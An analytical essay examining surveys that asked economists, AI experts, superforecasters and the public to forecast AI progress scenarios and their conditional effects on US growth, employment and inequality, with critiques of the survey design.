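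The scenarios describe what AI can do reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional, regardless of how widely it is adopted. AI that could replace every bookkeeper would count even if regulation kept offices from using it.

Respondents imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the scenario that best matched the world. They then gave the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. The average answers were:

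| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the economists' survey in February 2026 and expected faster progress. Their median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the economists' survey. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since the economists' survey began in October 2025. But the gap doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because it may also reflect who was asked. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the economists' survey and 23% of those in LEAP.

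### No option for "none of these"

When the institute published LEAP's first results in November 2025, a critic objected that someone who expected AI to stall had no scenario to choose. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher by 2030, and forecasters on Metaculus did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032. *Groupthink*, a commentary on the economists' survey, also calls the scenarios too optimistic.

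One of the LEAP report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that respondents only had to choose the best-matching scenario. A world with less progress than the slow scenario counts as slow, and a world with more than the rapid scenario counts as rapid. The author argued that respondents could understand this and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

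This reply works for the probabilities, because every possible future has a scenario that matches it best. It works less well when another forecast is conditional on a scenario. If two economists are asked about growth under slow progress, one might imagine the scenario as written while the other also includes futures in which AI hardly improves, so their answers would have different conditions.

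The choice of scenarios may also affect the probabilities people give. People unsure of an answer often favor the middle option, and every group gave the moderate scenario a probability between 41% and 47%. To measure this effect, the institute could give a random half of respondents an extra scenario in which AI stalls.

Events have since partly weakened the complaint. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which is no longer true in mathematics. Robots could still fall short of what the scenario describes.

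After a separate criticism, the institute reworded a result from LEAP's first wave in its report and launch post. It had asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario, but had reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone certain that the votes will split 30% slow, 50% moderate and 20% rapid would expect a 20% share for rapid progress, but would give it no chance of getting the most votes.

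The economists' survey asked for probabilities directly. It also showed respondents LEAP's preliminary averages, including an expected 22.3% vote share for the rapid scenario. Seeing these averages may have influenced the economists, although their own figure for that scenario was lower.

### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 policy researchers. Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the public also took part. The survey took eight hours on average.

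Respondents forecast US economic outcomes first unconditionally and then under each scenario. The researchers checked whether each person's answers were consistent and invited people to revise those that weren't. Most surveys about AI milestones lack this check, which changed the overall results only slightly here.

These are the economists' median forecasts for 2050, with growth averaged over the preceding five years:

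| | Baseline | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 75% | 73.1% | 75% | 80% |

The stated updates for 2030 are smaller. Rapid progress would raise annual growth from 2.5% to 3.3% and lower the share of adults in the labor force from 61% to 59.3%.

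Unemployment rises little because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Together, the medians for 2050 imply that about 55% of adults would have jobs in the baseline and 52% under rapid progress. Economists' median forecast for the typical household's income in 2050, adjusted for inflation, was $100,000 under rapid progress and about $93,000 in the baseline.

The labor force forecast depends partly on how the responses were weighted. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the underrepresented groups. Without this adjustment, the median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress would have been 58% instead of 55%.

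In the rapid scenario, the rate falls from today's 62% to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI, because the rate falls only to 59.2% in the slow scenario. The 4.2-point gap between the scenarios is 60% of the 7-point fall, or about 11 million people, which they round down.

This treats an answer about what to expect if AI progress is rapid as an answer about what that progress would cause. The researchers acknowledge that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways from one with slow progress. It might have had more investment or a more stable government, either of which could affect jobs directly.

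The survey asked respondents to forecast the causal effect of each policy, ignoring the conditions that might lead a government to adopt it. Under rapid progress, the median economist thought a federal job guarantee would raise labor force participation in 2030 by two percentage points and retraining support would raise it by one. But 13.7% of economists supported the job guarantee, while 71.8% supported retraining.

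### Why growth changes so little

Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%, yet their baseline forecast for growth is close to the recent rate of 2.4%. The two fit together once the conditional forecasts are taken into account. Weighting the medians for 2030 by the average probabilities gives:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

Even an economist certain of rapid AI progress would forecast growth of only 3.3%. The question is therefore why AI that outperforms every freelance programmer would add so little to growth.

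The economists' most common explanation was that AI's economic gains would take time. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Power plants, data centers and robot factories also take years to build. The economists also expected trade wars, an aging population and falling immigration to offset some of the gains. A few thought rapid progress could itself reduce growth, through social unrest, war or people leaving work in large numbers.

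The dates in the question are another reason. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, so AI could reach the rapid scenario almost a year after that period ends. The 3.3% is mostly a forecast of growth before AI reaches that level, and is weak evidence about growth in an economy that already has such AI.

The forecast for 2050 has the opposite problem, because the condition specifies what AI can do in 2030 but not what happens over the next two decades. Respondents had to guess whether AI would keep improving, how governments would respond and whether the economy would have adapted. If an economist expected growth to surge in the 2030s and fade by 2045, neither forecast would show it.

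Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently in a chart beside the questions. They could test this by hiding the chart from some respondents. But the economists' reasons for expecting delay would still apply without the chart, and a long record of steady growth is relevant evidence.

The forecast changes are substantial, though much smaller than predictions of an economic explosion. The researchers project that growth of 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050. The institute notes that the country last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, and that the richest tenth last held 80% of its wealth in 1939. AI experts expected faster growth, with a median forecast of 5.3% in 2050 under rapid progress. No group's median was close to the 30% a year that some researchers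 have discussed.

### Where economists disagree

The median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty. For 2050 under rapid progress, the economists were asked for a low estimate that growth had a 10% chance of falling below and a high estimate that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The median low estimate was 1%, and the median high estimate was 7%.

Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. For growth up to 2030, the parts were:

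| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The researchers conclude that economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. For labor force participation in 2050, the corresponding shares are 39.7% and 0.2%. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree about the future of AI but largely agree about the economics.

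Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress, with the middle half of their probabilities for slow progress running from 17% to 60%. The 0.3% is small despite this disagreement because, on average, they think the scenario makes little difference to growth. If rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, two economists who give it a 7% and a 20% chance would differ by only 0.13 points in their growth forecasts.

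Disagreement about how fast AI will progress could have mattered more if the economists had expected larger economic effects. In the researchers' hypothetical example, one forecaster expects growth of 8% under rapid progress and 2% otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 40% chance. Another expects 6% and 2.4%, and gives rapid progress a 10% chance. Disagreement about which scenario will occur then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 3%.

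The analysis also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave high and low estimates only for the baseline and for rapid progress. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about the economy. A rough calculation from the published medians suggests that this explains only about an eighth of the 16.1%, so it doesn't overturn the conclusion.

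### Which part of the scenario matters

Respondents might also disagree about growth because they imagined different AI capabilities. The rapid scenario combines scientific discovery, office work, management, art and robotics, and people who expected only some of these could still choose it as the best match. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. They think this had a limited effect on their results because most of the departures were in the same direction.

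That consistency helps when comparing economists with each other, but it doesn't show which AI ability drives their forecasts. Suppose an economist raises their growth forecast from 2.5% to 3.3% under rapid progress. They might think that AI able to do all office work would raise growth to 3.0% by itself, with robots adding the rest. Or they might think that automating office work would change nothing without robots, because construction, transport and care would hold the economy back. The published forecast is consistent with both beliefs. But if AI mastered office work while robots still struggled with dishwashers, the economist would forecast 3.0% under the first belief and 2.5% under the second.

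The forecasts for types of work suggest that robots account for some of the expected effect of rapid AI progress. In the economists' medians for 2050, rapid progress cuts the share of the labor force in skilled trades and industry from 11% to 8%, a fall of more than a quarter. The share in business and analytical jobs falls by less than a tenth, from 22% to about 20%. An economist who uses the 3.5% growth forecast to judge the effect of better chatbots may therefore overestimate that effect, because some of the growth may come from robots.

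Respondents also divided 100 points among five areas of AI progress according to their economic importance. The points can rank the areas, but they don't show how much growth respondents expect from each one. To find that, the researchers would need separate forecasts conditional on rapid progress in mental work alone and in robotics alone.

### Vivid descriptions

Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. A scenario can't be more probable than any one of its parts, but an added detail may supply a cause that makes the whole easier to imagine. In an experiment from the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked about a break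 alone.

The rapid scenario has plenty of such detail. One AI agent writes a prizewinning novel, turns it into a film and negotiates the contracts, while others run the publishing company and the film studio. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the best match, so they didn't have to believe every detail. All three scenarios are also vivid, and because their probabilities must add up to 100%, vividness could raise one scenario's probability only by lowering another's.

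The survey doesn't measure this effect, and research on other AI forecasts shows only that wording matters in general. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that estimates of when AI will reach a given level can differ by 10 to 15 years depending on framing, even with the same definition.

A vivid description may help with the conditional forecasts. The students who supposed an election result barely changed their forecasts, perhaps because they failed to imagine what knowing it would be like. An economist who has read about robots fixing the plumbing may imagine the scenario more fully than one told only to suppose "rapid progress". To keep the description from influencing estimates of the scenario's probability, researchers could ask for that probability first, in plain terms, and show the full description only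 before the conditional questions.

### How the panel's forecasts changed

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can directly measure how their views change. In LEAP's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute for the first time repeated a question from summer 2025, which asked respondents to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a scale. The average answer rose among experts and rose more among superforecasters.

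The public's average rose by only 0.07 points. The share of experts who thought the most likely outcome was a technology of the century, such as electricity, grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice rose from a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, to a technology of the century.

Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one point, and the other 74% stayed within a point of their first answer. Some of these changes may only reflect people answering a vague question slightly differently on a different day. The rise in the average is better evidence of a real change, since random variation should mostly cancel out, but it doesn't show which news caused the change. The survey also closed months before AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis.

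The eighth wave also covered artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming they would, the median expert expected that agreement by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

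The 2050 date is a conditional forecast, though the institute's heading presents it as the date by which experts expect such AI. Someone who held both of the experts' medians would give it a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). The panel's other answers imply that this person's probability would reach 50% around 2057. The institute doesn't compare the 2050 date with an earlier answer, so the date doesn't show whether the panel's timelines became shorter.

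Panelists also made a shorter-term forecast of how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Length here means the time a task takes human experts. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with AI's level of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the rise the experts predicted over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

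In the ninth wave, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, smaller AI disasters, cybercrime and democratic decline. Repeating these questions after a milestone would show whether the panel's view of the danger had changed along with its view of AI's abilities.

The institute doesn't appear to have ever compared the panel's realized updates with the updates its members had stated in advance. The change on the importance scale is a realized update, but no stated update for it has been published. For the economic forecasts, panelists have said how growth would differ under each scenario, but there is no realized update to compare yet because nobody will know which scenario happened until the end of 2030.

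Conditional forecasts can be partly tested sooner, because a panelist's overall growth forecast should change whenever their probabilities do. In February 2026, LEAP's median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance and forecast growth in 2050 of 3% overall and 5% under rapid progress. If these were one person's average expectations, they would imply 2.5% growth without rapid progress. If that person later raised the chance of rapid progress to 50%, their overall forecast should rise to about 3.75%. If it stayed at 3%, either their view of AI's effects had also changed or their conditional forecast had been a poor guide to how they would update.

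The test works only if probabilities change by a large amount. The median probability of rapid progress was twice as high among LEAP's economists as among those in the economists' survey, yet both groups forecast growth of 2.5% up to 2030. Their conditional forecasts imply that this difference should raise forecast growth by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to detect in groups of 54 and 66 people.
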